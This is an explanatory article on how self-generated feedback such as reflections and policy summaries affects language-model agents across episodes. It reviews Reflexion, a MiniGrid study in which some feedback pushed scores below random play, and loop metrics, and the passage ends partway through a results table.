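# Why self-generated feedback can make language-model agents worse across episodes

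## Episodes, feedback and what counts as getting worse

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, to do tasks that take many steps. The model receives a description of the current situation and generates the next action. Ordinary software then carries out the action and returns a new description. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails, or the agent reaches a step limit. One complete attempt is called an episode, or trial. The language model is called the agent's backbone model, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed across episodes.

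A language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour, because its output also depends on the text in its input. After a failed episode, many agents write a note on what went wrong, which becomes part of their input at the next attempt. Self-generated feedback is text that an agent writes about its own behaviour and later reads. It takes few resources to produce, and a person can inspect it. It raised success rates in many published tests but lowered them in others. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) recorded agents that scored below a player choosing its moves at random.

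### A task as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of a task with many steps is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets it out as an exchange. At each step the agent receives a state and selects an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a number, the reward, and a new state. One function holds all the rules of the environment:

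p(s′, r | s, a)

This is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the agent took action a in state s. The formula depends only on the present state and action. This restriction, called the Markov property, means that the state must contain everything from the past that still matters for the future. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a good policy has a high expected return, which is the expected sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode. After the episode, the environment resets, and "the next episode begins independently of how the previous one ended."

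A simple example is a grid of three cells in a row. The agent starts in the left cell, the goal is the right cell, and the actions are Left and Right. A move into the wall leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives 0, and the episode ends after four steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. The state is the number of the agent's cell. The policy "always go right" needs two steps and has a return of 1. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step reaches the goal within four steps exactly half the time, so its expected return is 0.5. The policy "always go left" has a return of 0, so even in this small grid an agent can do worse than chance.

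In many tasks the agent cannot observe the whole state. A description of a kitchen, for example, does not list the contents of a closed drawer. Researchers call such a task a partially observable process, and a good policy for it has to use the history of observations, not just the latest one. A competent player in the corridor doesn't need a record of past moves, but an agent in the kitchen will search the same drawers again if it has no record of which ones it has opened.

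### A language model as the policy

To use a language model as a policy, one writes the state into its prompt, the text it receives as input, and reads an action from its reply. Yang and colleagues instructed the model to "act as a policy for a Markov Decision Process". Their prompt contains a key to the symbols of a small grid (W for a wall, G for the goal, an arrow for the agent), the current grid, the allowed actions, and a request to choose one with a short reason. The model keeps nothing between calls, so information from an earlier step can influence the next action only if it is in the prompt.

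How much of the past goes in is up to the designer. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) the agent receives each new observation at the end of a conversation that holds every earlier step of the episode. The household-task template in *TrajEvolve* (2026) includes a step count and a limited number of the most recent observations and actions. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, write the general arrangement in a form that amounts to

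π(a | x, ρ, C, h)

where π is the model with its fixed weights, x the task, ρ the public rules of the environment, h the history of the present episode and C whatever text the agent carries over from earlier episodes. A reset empties h. With the weights fixed, C is the only place where learning across episodes can happen, and also the only route by which an earlier episode can do damage.

### What goes back into the prompt, and when

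The simplest form of feedback is the trajectory, the raw record of observations, actions and outcomes. Feedback can also include rewards, either for the last action or as a running total. Yang and colleagues also tested policy feedback, in which the model must summarise its current strategy each time it acts, and the summary appears in its next prompt. A reflection adds an explanation of why an attempt failed and what to do next. A lesson is a rule, summary or skill that a model has distilled from one or more trajectories. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores lessons about both facts (where the toilet-paper hanger usually is in a bathroom) and procedures (to cool an object, put it in the fridge, wait, take it out).

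Observations and rewards come from the environment and are true of the episode in which they arose. Policy summaries, reflections and lessons are model output and can be false, and false ones look the same as true ones in the prompt. Trajectories can also contain false statements, since many agents write out their reasoning between actions and the record includes it. Distillation also removes from the text the events that would expose a mistake. Ye and colleagues link each lesson to its source trajectories, but only the model that rewrites the lessons can follow those links, and the acting agent reads only the lessons.

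The effect of feedback depends as much on when it is used as on its content. Within an episode, the environment responds one step after the agent writes a strategy summary. Across episodes of a single task, the reset usually restores the same situation, so even a very specific note ("the lamp is on desk 1") remains correct. In a different task the lamp may be somewhere else, so only the general parts of the note carry over. Consolidation, the rewriting of stored experience into lessons, mostly serves to carry knowledge between different tasks.

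### Three test environments

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text version of household chores, such as heating a potato and putting it on the counter. It has six types of task and 134 test games set in rooms that do not appear in the training games. A failed action returns the message "Nothing happens".

WebShop (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. The agent searches, opens pages and chooses options, but it receives a reward, between 0 and 1, only when it buys.

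ScienceWorld (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text world of ten connected locations where an agent carries out 30 kinds of elementary-school science task, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The agent's score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as it meets subgoals.

### The Reflexion loop

The expectation that feedback helps comes mostly from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Its method has five steps: act, evaluate, reflect, store and retry. In one ALFWorld example of these steps, the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The acting model searches the drawers, then finds the mug on desk 1, which also has a lamp. It picks up the mug, walks to desk 2 and tries twice to use the lamp on desk 1, but nothing happens either time.

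An evaluator then scores the trajectory. For ALFWorld, this can be a hand-written rule that stops the attempt if the same action has produced the same response for more than three cycles, or if the agent has taken more than 30 actions. A language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a new reflection. In the example, it writes that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that the next trial should start there. The program adds this text to a memory that holds at most one to three reflections, resets the room and starts again. On the second trial, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and switches on the lamp.

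The diagnosis in that reflection is only half right. Knowing the lamp's location helped, but the order of search was not the problem, since the successful trial also took the mug first. The method assumes that agents can accurately diagnose their own failures, as Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) point out in *Honest Lying*. Here the mistake did no harm because the reflection also gave the lamp's location correctly.

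In 2023, Shinn and colleagues reported that the reflecting agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over a series of trials, an improvement of 22 percentage points over the same agent without reflections. The agent without reflections also reset and tried again after failing, but it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. They also reported results on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on three collections of programming problems.

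| Test | Backbone model | Without Reflexion (%) | With Reflexion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest, Rust | GPT-4 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| LeetCode, hard problems | GPT-4 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| HotPotQA with search | GPT-4 | 39 | 51 |
| HotPotQA with search | GPT-3.5-turbo | 26 | 38 |
| HotPotQA with search | text-davinci-003 | 30 | 55 |
| MBPP, Rust | GPT-4 | 70.9 | 75.4 |
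| MBPP, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| HumanEval, Python | StarChat-beta | 26 | 26 |

On HotPotQA, Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a reflection adds anything to the record it summarises. Giving the agent its latest trajectory improved its score, and adding a reflection raised it by a further 8 points. This is good evidence that the reflections contained usable information for those questions and models.

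In the same paper, reflection brought no gain in some settings. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues ran the agent on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials because they saw no sign of improvement and the reflections were not helpful. They suggest that WebShop requires more varied exploration than the method produces, whereas in ALFWorld the agent can see which actions are available. With StarChat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, average accuracy over eight runs was the same with and without reflection. They took this to mean that the ability to specify self-corrections emerges in stronger, larger models. In the HotPotQA rows, however, text-davinci-003 gained about twice as much as GPT-4, which makes it doubtful that the gain simply increases with model strength.

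Accuracy declined in two of the programming results. For the decline on MBPP in Python, Shinn and colleagues point to the tests that the agent wrote for itself. Of the programs that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval. A wrong program that passes is submitted too early, which explains a missed improvement but not a decline, because the agent would have submitted that program anyway. Accuracy falls only if correct programs become incorrect. This could have happened on MBPP, because 59% of the programs that failed the agent's own tests were correct and were sent back for unnecessary repair. The other decline was on the 50 hardest Rust problems, when the agent reflected without running any tests. Accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, or from 30 problems to 26. Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was already right, and it kept making harmful edits. A difference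 of four problems is small, but its direction fits the MBPP result.

### Worse than what?

A random policy picks each action by chance. The version that Wang and colleagues use draws from the actions that the simulator accepts as valid at that step. Its score is a baseline for an agent that ignores its observations. If an agent scores lower, its choices keep it from the goal more often than random ones would, as "always go left" does in the corridor, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the result. The comparison cannot show that feedback is to blame, because the agent might score as badly without it. The random policy's score also depends on the step limit. In the corridor, it succeeds half the time with four steps but a quarter of the time with two. For tasks where the agent has to write its own search query, a fixed rule is a more informative baseline. Yao and colleagues use a rule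 that searches WebShop for the exact text of the instruction and buys the first result, which fully satisfies 9.6% of requests.

The no-memory baseline is the same agent on the same tasks with nothing carried over from earlier episodes. If the carried text is the only difference, a lower score with it means that the text did harm on average. The score doesn't show which property of the text was harmful, since notes also make the prompt longer and compete with the task description. Unequal numbers of attempts can also skew the comparison, and this is easier to miss. An agent with notes often gets several tries at a task while the baseline gets one, and the HumanEval figure of 80.1% is for a single sample. The coin-tosser in the corridor learns nothing, yet its chance of having succeeded at least once rises from 50% after one episode to 75% after two and about 94% after four.

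Memory-free retry removes that advantage. In the design of Bai and colleagues, all conditions share the same first trial. If it fails, each condition starts again from a reset with the same number of trials left and the same step limit, but the memory-free agent receives no text from its earlier failures. It may still act differently, because a language model's output normally varies between runs, and some failed tasks succeed on a plain second try. The difference in success rate between agents with and without notes is then the effect of the notes. The conditions still differ in compute, since writing the notes takes extra model calls. Dixit and colleagues use a related test to sort individual failures. They rerun a task with the memory wiped before every trial, and call the case "memory-harmful" if the agent now solves it faster and "task-hard" if it still fails.

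The measure of success can hide a decline as well. Shinn and colleagues report the cumulative share of ALFWorld tasks solved, and a task once solved stays solved, so their curve cannot fall from one trial to the next. Harm in such a design shows only as a smaller rise than that of the retrying agent. On WebShop the average reward and the success rate can move separately, because the reward is

type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

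If a request names two attributes, one colour and a maximum price, the right kind of shoe in the wrong colour earns 3/4 of the reward and counts as a failure. Results from single runs should also be interpreted cautiously. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced the prompting method used in Shinn and colleagues' ALFWorld agent, reports success rates on that benchmark ranging from 48% in its worst trial to 71% in its best, without any feedback from earlier episodes.

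## A grid-navigation test in which feedback led to scores below random play

In July 2025, Yang and colleagues used two language models to choose an agent's actions in three layouts of MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that researchers use to test reinforcement learning. The agent occupies one cell and faces one of four directions. It can turn left, turn right or move forward one cell, and an episode succeeds when the agent reaches the goal.

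The smallest layout is an empty 5×5 room. Its outer ring is wall, which leaves the agent nine cells, including the goal. The agent starts each episode here at a random position, according to Farama Foundation's *Empty*, the documentation page for these rooms. The 16×16 room is also empty, but the agent always starts in the corner opposite the goal, and the shortest route takes 27 steps (26 moves forward and one turn). In the 9×9 layout, a wall separates the agent from the goal in the far corner, and the agent has to find the opening in it, according to Farama Foundation's *Crossing*. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), which used the same layout, reports that the wall and the opening change position in every episode.

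The two backbone models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 1.5 billion. Yang and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each combination of prompt, model and layout. For comparison, they ran a random policy and trained a policy for each layout with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The trained policies reached the goal every time after 30,000 to 3 million training steps, depending on the layout.

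### From the base prompt to policy feedback

The base prompt describes the task and shows the current grid. Yang and colleagues then added one element at a time:

1. Chain-of-thought instructions, which tell the model to analyse the situation and consider the effect of each action.
2. Dynamics feedback, which gives the last action and the grid before and after it.
3. Reward feedback, which gives the reward for the last action.
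4. Cumulative reward feedback, which gives the number of steps so far and the total reward.
5. Policy feedback, which gives the agent's own summary of its strategy.
6. The same policy feedback, kept when one episode ends and the next begins.

Two more prompts added only cumulative reward feedback or only policy feedback to the base prompt.

The reward lines contain very little information. MiniGrid gives a reward only when the agent reaches the goal, which also ends the episode. Every earlier step earns zero, whether the agent moved closer or walked into a wall. The grid in the prompt already shows the agent, the walls and the goal, so, as in the corridor, a good player needs no record of the past. Feedback could still help a weak model, for example by showing it which way the arrow points after a left turn. But it had no hidden facts to supply, unlike a note recording which drawer holds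 the mug.

The published code shows how policy feedback works. The model has to reply in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. Without policy feedback the fields are "action" and "reason". With it there is a third, "policy", which the prompt defines as a summary of the "current policy behind the action selection". The program carries out the action and copies the third field into the next prompt, under the words "The previous policy is summarized as". (A printed example of the full prompt omits the third field, but without it the program would have no summary to copy.)

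Suppose the agent is in the top-left corner of the 5×5 room, facing up. It might turn right and describe its policy as "turn right to face the goal". That policy was sensible for one step, but the agent now faces right, and if the model follows the summary at the next step, the agent will turn again and face down. A vaguer summary, such as "move towards the goal and avoid walls", would do no harm but would add nothing to the task description.

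This procedure is a harsher test than Reflexion's. No evaluator scores the attempt, and the prompt has no place to report whether the last episode succeeded. If the model fills in the fields in the order listed, it also writes its summary after choosing the action, so the summary describes a choice it has already made. The same order weakens the chain-of-thought condition, because the reply must be JSON only, with "action" before "reason".

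### Success rates and rewards

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal. Each row that starts with a plus sign includes everything in the rows above it, back to the base prompt.

| Prompt or policy | 5×5, Llama | 5×5, Qwen | 16×16, Llama | 16×16, Qwen | 9×9, Llama | 9×9, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 44 | 44 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Trained PPO policy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
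| Base prompt | 98 | 80 | 98 | 100 | 31 | 29 |
| + chain of thought | 98 | 92 | 94 | 97 | 36 | 35 |
| + dynamics feedback | 96 | 0 | 64 | 82 | 22 | 0 |
| + reward feedback | 93 | 63 | 63 | 89 | 18 | 0 |
| + cumulative reward | 95 | 61 | 79 | 99 | 30 | 10 |
| + policy feedback | 33 | 88 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 20 |
| + policy feedback kept across episodes | 9 | not run | 0 | not run | 0 | not run |
| Base prompt and cumulative reward only | 96 | 86 | 83 | 97 | 29 | 20 |
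| Base prompt and policy feedback only | 0 | 81 | 0 | 87 | 0 | 15 |

Average rewards for the main conditions mostly follow the same pattern:

| Prompt or policy | 5×5, Llama | 5×5, Qwen | 16×16, Llama | 16×16, Qwen | 9×9, Llama | 9×9, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Trained PPO policy | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
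| Base prompt | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.728 | 0.815 | 0.177 | 0.170 |
| All feedback except policy | 0.677 | 0.392 | 0.448 | 0.776 | 0.156 | 0.038 |
| All feedback | 0.170 | 0.568 | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| All feedback, policy kept across episodes | 0.030 | not run | 0.000 | not run | 0.000 | not run |
| Base prompt and policy feedback only | 0.000 | 0.559 | 0.000 | 0.572 | 0.000 | 0.071 |

Llama did worse because of the policy feedback. In the 5×5 room, its success rate was 95% with every other kind of feedback but fell to 33% when Yang and colleagues added the policy summary. With only the summary added to the base prompt, Llama never reached the goal in any layout.

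Qwen's results are less regular. With policy feedback alone, it kept success rates of 81%, 87% and 15% in the three layouts. Adding policy feedback to all the other kinds lowered Qwen's success rate from 99% to 69% in the 16×16 room but raised it from 61% to 88% in the 5×5 room. Its worst results came with dynamics feedback, which lowered its success rate from 92% to 0% in the 5×5 room and from 35% to 0% in the 9×9 layout. Dynamics feedback accurately records what happened, so text can push an agent below random play without being self-generated or false.

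### Which differences exceed sampling error

A success rate from 100 episodes can be several points off. If two agents have the same true success rate p, the difference between their observed rates has a standard error of

√(2p(1 − p) / 100)

Random play scored 44% and Llama with the summary scored 33%, a gap of 11 percentage points. The pooled rate is 38.5%, which gives a standard error of 6.9 points for the gap. The gap is therefore 1.6 standard errors, and two equally good players would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. This is weak evidence that Llama played worse than chance. There is strong evidence that the summary hurt its play, because the same agent scored 95% without it.

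For the lower scores, however, the gap between 44% and 9% is 5.6 standard errors, and the gap between 44% and 0% is 7.5. In the 16×16 room, random play succeeded 11 times and Llama with policy feedback never did. Chance would produce that split less than once in a thousand comparisons. In the 9×9 layout, the split is six to zero, which chance would produce about 3% of the time. That is weak evidence in a study with 51 language-model results.

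These calculations treat the episodes as independent, but the 16×16 room is identical every time, so its episodes differ only through randomness in the model's output. If that randomness was small, 100 episodes may amount to a few distinct attempts. The calculations also cover only one wording of the policy instruction.

The random player's 44% score depends on which actions it could choose. MiniGrid has seven actions, but only the two turns and the forward move have any effect in these layouts. The prompt offers those three and "Done", which does nothing. Yang and colleagues do not specify which set the random policy used. If it drew from all seven, more than half its steps had no effect, on average, and a random player with the prompt's four options would have scored above 44%. Llama would then have fallen further below chance than the comparison shows.

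### The effect of keeping the summary across episodes

Carrying the policy summary into the next episode could lower Llama's score only in the 5×5 room. In the other two layouts, Llama already scored zero when each episode began without an old summary, and Yang and colleagues did not run Qwen in this condition. The only evidence here of harm across episodes is therefore Llama's drop from 33% to 9% in the 5×5 room.

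The drop is 4.2 standard errors if the episodes are independent, but carrying the summary forward makes each episode depend on earlier ones. A bad summary can spoil the next episode and is also the starting point for the next summary. If the 100 episodes formed a single chain, they are closer to one long trial than to 100 short ones, and a second chain might have gone differently. If the nine successes came early, the summary probably deteriorated as the model rewrote it, but Yang and colleagues left out the learning curve for this condition because rewards stayed near zero in all three layouts.

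The room also affects how useful a carried summary can be. In the 5×5 room, the starting position changes, so directions that fit one episode can be wrong in the next. In the 16×16 room, "go right to the wall, turn right, go down to the goal" works every time. A summary was most likely to help in the 16×16 room, but Llama with policy feedback had no successes there to summarize.

### The rewards do not fit a 100-step limit

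According to both Farama Foundation pages, a success in these layouts earns

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit)

and a failure earns 0. Yang and colleagues give the step limit as 100. In the 16×16 room, even a perfect route of 27 steps would then earn only 0.757. Yet the trained policy averaged 0.920 and Qwen with the base prompt averaged 0.815. The 9×9 layout has the same problem. Its shortest route takes at least 13 steps, for a maximum of 0.883, and the trained policy averaged 0.950.

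The most likely explanation is that the larger layouts had higher step limits. The sample code in Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* sets the limit to four times the square of the grid's side unless the user chooses another. rlevo, an independent software package that reproduces the empty room, uses the same default. This gives 100 steps for the 5×5 room, 324 for the 9×9 layout and 1,024 for the 16×16 room. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also reports that larger MiniGrid environments have higher limits, and *Ranking Policy Decisions* gives 322 steps for the 9×9 layout.

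The random policy's successes also suggest that the step limit was higher than 100. Crossing the 16×16 room takes at least 26 forward moves in useful directions. In 100 steps, even a player choosing randomly among only the three working actions would make about 33 forward moves, scattered in every direction, and would hardly ever reach the far corner. Reaching it in 11 of 100 attempts is plausible with 1,024 steps.

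The program also cannot have stopped episodes after 100 steps while using 1,024 in the reward formula, because every success would then have earned at least 0.912. If the real limit was 1,024, Qwen's score of 0.815 means it took about 210 steps on a route that needs 27.

At least one reported average reward is impossible under the standard formula, whatever the step limit. With all feedback in the 9×9 layout, Qwen succeeded in 20 of 100 episodes and had an average reward of 0.019. The formula gives at least 0.1 for a success, even on the last step, so 20 successes in 100 episodes must average at least 0.020. Because of this discrepancy and the uncertain step limits, the success rates are a safer measure than the rewards.

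In the 5×5 room, the stated step limit matches the default, so the rewards can be converted into steps. Llama's successful episodes with the base prompt took 26 steps on average, while the trained policy took between five and six. Llama rarely failed, but it wandered around a room of only nine cells. Its successful episodes took 54 steps with all feedback and 74 when the summary carried over, compared with 57 for random play.

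### Model and layout

Qwen has less than a fifth as many weights as Llama and did much better with policy summaries. But the study tested only one model from each family, so it can't show whether smaller models are less vulnerable. The two models also differ in developer, training data and fine-tuning, any of which could affect how literally a model follows a sentence about its "previous policy".

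Policy feedback alone also lowered Qwen's success rate from 100% to 87% in the 16×16 room and from 29% to 15% in the 9×9 layout. Both falls exceed two standard errors. In the 5×5 room, its success rate barely changed (from 80% to 81%).

It is just as hard to tell which feature of a layout matters. Yang and colleagues describe the 16×16 room as more complex than the 5×5 room, but with the base prompt, Qwen did better in the larger room and Llama did equally well in both. The fixed start may have made the larger room easier, since moving forward to the wall, turning right and moving forward again always works, whereas a random start requires a new decision each time. The larger room probably also allowed ten times as many steps. The 9×9 layout has a different size, a moving wall and its own step limit, so its low scores can't be attributed to any one of these.

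Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied grid size and wall density separately in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on fully visible MiniGrid layouts and measured the share of its moves that lay on a shortest route. On grids without walls, the share averaged 100% across sizes from 7×7 to 15×15. Averaged over wall densities, it fell from 97.3% at 7×7 to 78.7% at 15×15, and on the densest mazes it was 66.6%. For this model, size made the task harder only when there were walls. The low scores on Yang and colleagues' 9×9 layout fit this pattern, though their agent also had to keep track of its direction, while GPT-OSS-20B could choose up, down, left or right.

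### Does extra text dilute attention?

Yang and colleagues attribute the damage from policy feedback to misleading or irrelevant information. More generally, they write that "simply appending more feedback can dilute the model's attention", leaving less for the parts of the prompt that matter. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier text as it produces each new word. The researchers inferred these causes from the scores and did not measure attention or analyse the agents' trajectories or the policy summaries.

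Some evidence suggests that feedback can hurt by making the prompt longer and diluting its content. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, gave their agents only the current and previous grids because longer histories had caused looping and distraction. They report this as an observation from building the test and give no scores for the longer prompts. In the MiniGrid study, dynamics feedback adds two more copies of the grid to the prompt, each with 256 symbols in the 16×16 room and 25 in the 5×5 room. With this feedback, Llama's success fell from 94% to 64% in the larger room but by only two points in the smaller one, as would be expected if longer prompts caused dilution.

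Prompt length doesn't explain the zeros, though. Cumulative reward feedback and policy feedback each add a short passage to the base prompt, but Llama scored 96%, 83% and 29% in the three layouts with cumulative reward feedback and zero in all three with policy feedback. Some longer prompts also did better than shorter ones. In the 5×5 room, Llama scored 0% with policy feedback alone and 33% when the prompt also contained the chain-of-thought instructions and every other kind of feedback. Qwen went from 0% to 63% when a line about the last reward followed the dynamics feedback. If extra text mainly diluted attention, these additions should not have raised the scores.

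The content of the summaries may better explain Llama's result. A model that has just read "turn right to face the goal" as its own policy may turn right again, and an agent that keeps repeating one turn never leaves its cell. Having to write a summary could also do harm in itself, because it changes the reply format, and a model that produces invalid replies might score zero even if nothing it reads misleads it. Yang and colleagues do not report how often replies were invalid.

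Three extra conditions would separate these explanations. In the first, the program would discard the model's summary, to test the effect of writing it. In the second, the program would insert a neutral passage of the same length, to test dilution. In the third, it would insert a correct strategy written by a person. If Llama still failed with correct advice, false content could not be the whole cause.

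### Can language models plan unaided?

Yang and colleagues conclude more broadly from the study that "on their own, LLMs cannot effectively plan or reason". They side with researchers who hold that language models retrieve remembered plans rather than construct new ones. As further evidence, they tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 14B and QwQ 32B, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each model received the base prompt for each layout and had to write the whole sequence of actions at once, with no feedback.

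Yang and colleagues judged all three of DeepSeek's answers to be failures. In the 5×5 room, it wrote that a right turn from facing up leaves the agent facing down. In the 16×16 room, it gave only the first move. For the 9×9 layout, it wrote that it had no details of the grid and made up an example. QwQ's plan for the 5×5 room stopped one cell short because it placed the goal one row too high. For the 16×16 room, its answer was a short program that moves the agent to the wall, turns it and moves it to the next wall. Yang and colleagues counted this as complete, although the task has no command for moving until the agent reaches a wall. QwQ produced no plan for the 9×9 layout.

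Six answers are too few to measure a success rate. In two of them, a model guessed at a layout that the prompt was supposed to contain, which is primarily a failure to read the input rather than to plan. Neither model received any feedback, so the test provides no evidence about why feedback hurt Llama.

Even in 2025, the conclusion was too broad to apply to language models in general. *Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on an open grid with a known goal. Agents based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Gemini did extremely well with every prompt, while two small Gemma models got stuck in the first row or column. When the goal was hidden and moved between episodes, none of the agents could reliably search the whole grid.

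The 2026 results contradict it more directly. Yang and colleagues had stressed that the 9×9 layout requires the agent to break the task into two steps, first reaching the opening and then the goal. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a harder version, in which it had to fetch a key to open a door blocking the way, and it succeeded in all 100 attempts. Sandfuchs and colleagues tested nine models, without code or other tools, on 19×21 grids where the agent sees only the areas around itself and the goal. The reasoning models reliably reached the goal in all three layouts, though not by the shortest route, while ordinary instruction-following models were inconsistent.

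Language models can also solve such tasks by writing a program that acts for them. In *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation*, Boulet, Hinaut and Moulin-Frier (2025) gave a coding agent based on GPT-5-mini 20 MiniGrid tasks. When the whole map was visible and the agent could read MiniGrid's code and run experiments, it wrote working controllers for all but one. It did much worse when it could only submit a program and see the score. So feedback from the environment helped this agent when it could choose what to test.

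Self-written notes have also helped stronger models in a task that depends on earlier moves. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) used mazes that the agent never sees from above, so it has to work out the map from its own moves. Given only the raw record of its moves, GPT-4o Mini solved 11% of attempts in the simplest 3×3 mazes, compared with 24.3% for random play, so an agent can score below chance even without self-written notes.

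Potapov then had agents write a note about their position and plans before each action. In 5×4 mazes with rivers and pits, GPT-5.5 improved from 30% to 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 40% to 70%, though over only a few runs. GPT-4o Mini and three other lighter models scored zero with notes, but none had scored above 3% without them, so those mazes were too hard to show whether notes harmed the weaker models.

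## Repeated actions as a route to scores below chance

In the MiniGrid tests, Llama with its own policy summary reached the goal less often than a player choosing moves at random. Useless advice alone should not cause this, because an agent that ignored its notes would score about what it scored without them, and one that also ignored the grid might still reach the goal by chance. To score below chance, an agent has to make moves that keep it from the goal, as "always go left" did in the corridor, and it can do this just by repeating actions.

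### A random player and a repeating player

An agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a two-by-two room, and its goal is the top-right cell. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. An agent that picks moves at random reaches the goal within ten steps 75% of the time and within twenty steps 95% of the time.

A second player also ignores the room. It draws two moves at random before the episode and alternates between them until the end. Of the 16 possible pairs, counting those that use the same move twice, only two (up then right, and right then up) lead to the goal, so this player succeeds 12.5% of the time. Extra steps don't help, because if it hasn't reached the goal after two steps, it never will.

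Any single move is equally random for both players, so the second player does worse only because its moves depend on each other. If every move has a fixed result, the random player's success rate is the average over all possible sequences of moves. A player that ignores the room can score below that average only if it favours sequences that fail, and most repetitive sequences fail in a maze.

The step limit makes the difference larger. Suppose that from any cell, random play has at least a probability q of reaching the goal within the next d steps. The probability that it is still failing after n stretches of d steps is then at most

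(1 − q)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. For a player stuck in a cycle, the probability of failing stays at 1.

An agent that looks at the room can also get stuck. If its action depends only on the current state and involves no randomness, then once it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop indefinitely. Random variation in the model's output can break the loop. Including the history in the prompt can too, because the prompt is then different on the second visit to a cell. But the model could also continue a pattern of actions in the history. The experiments on this question all used the history of a single episode, so applying their results to notes carried across a reset is an inference.

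### How often agents loop

*TIDE* (2026), a February 2026 study of 17 models, treats an episode as a path through the states of the environment. A cycle is a stretch of the path that leaves a state and returns to it, with no smaller cycle inside. An action that changes nothing also counts as a cycle. A loop is a cycle that exactly repeats the one just before it, with the same states and the same actions. The loop ratio is

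LR = actions spent in loops ÷ total actions

A single return to an earlier state doesn't count as a loop, since an agent may go back to try another way. If an agent in the four-cell room moves right, left, right, left, right, left, the first pair of moves is a cycle and the other two pairs are loops, so its loop ratio is 4/6, or 67%.

The published pseudocode may count fewer loops than this definition. It compares each new cycle with the last one that closed, and counts a loop only if the new cycle starts where that one ended. When an agent moves back and forth between two cells, a new cycle closes at every step, so this condition never holds. Read literally, the pseudocode counts only single actions repeated without effect, such as walking into the same wall. If the actual code works the same way, the reported ratios are too low.

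*TIDE* also measures whether the history of the episode helps. Its score for an agent is the area under the curve of tasks solved over time:

AUV = (1/T) × Σ (Pₜ + Pₜ₊₁)/2, summed from t = 0 to T − 1

Here Pₜ is the share of tasks solved within t steps and T is the number of steps evaluated, so early successes earn more than late ones. The memory index is the difference that the history makes:

MI = AUV with the full history − AUV with only the task and the latest observation

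A negative memory index means the agent did better without a record of its own moves. The contrast is clearest in two of the five environments, FrozenLake and WebShop. FrozenLake is a fully visible grid where the agent must reach a target and avoid holes, while WebShop hides most products until the agent searches for them. In the table, success and loop ratios are percentages, and the memory index is in points out of 100.

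| Model | FrozenLake success | FrozenLake loop ratio | FrozenLake memory index | WebShop success | WebShop loop ratio | WebShop memory index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 59.0 | 32.0 | +3.3 | 15.0 | 36.7 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 61.0 | 37.7 | −0.5 | 20.8 | 5.7 | +11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 | 20.8 | 2.1 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.0 | 9.5 | −1.4 | 26.8 | 1.6 | +16.6 |
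| GLM-4 9B | 10.0 | 16.7 | −5.5 | 16.4 | 1.5 | +8.7 |
| GLM-4 32B | 67.0 | 5.1 | +5.5 | 25.4 | 0.1 | +14.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.0 | 63.3 | −1.5 | 6.6 | 17.5 | +3.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 62.0 | 1.4 | −21.9 | 22.6 | 35.7 | +13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.0 | 0.0 | −2.2 | 38.4 | 0.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 0.2 | +1.7 | 43.2 | 0.0 | +26.1 |

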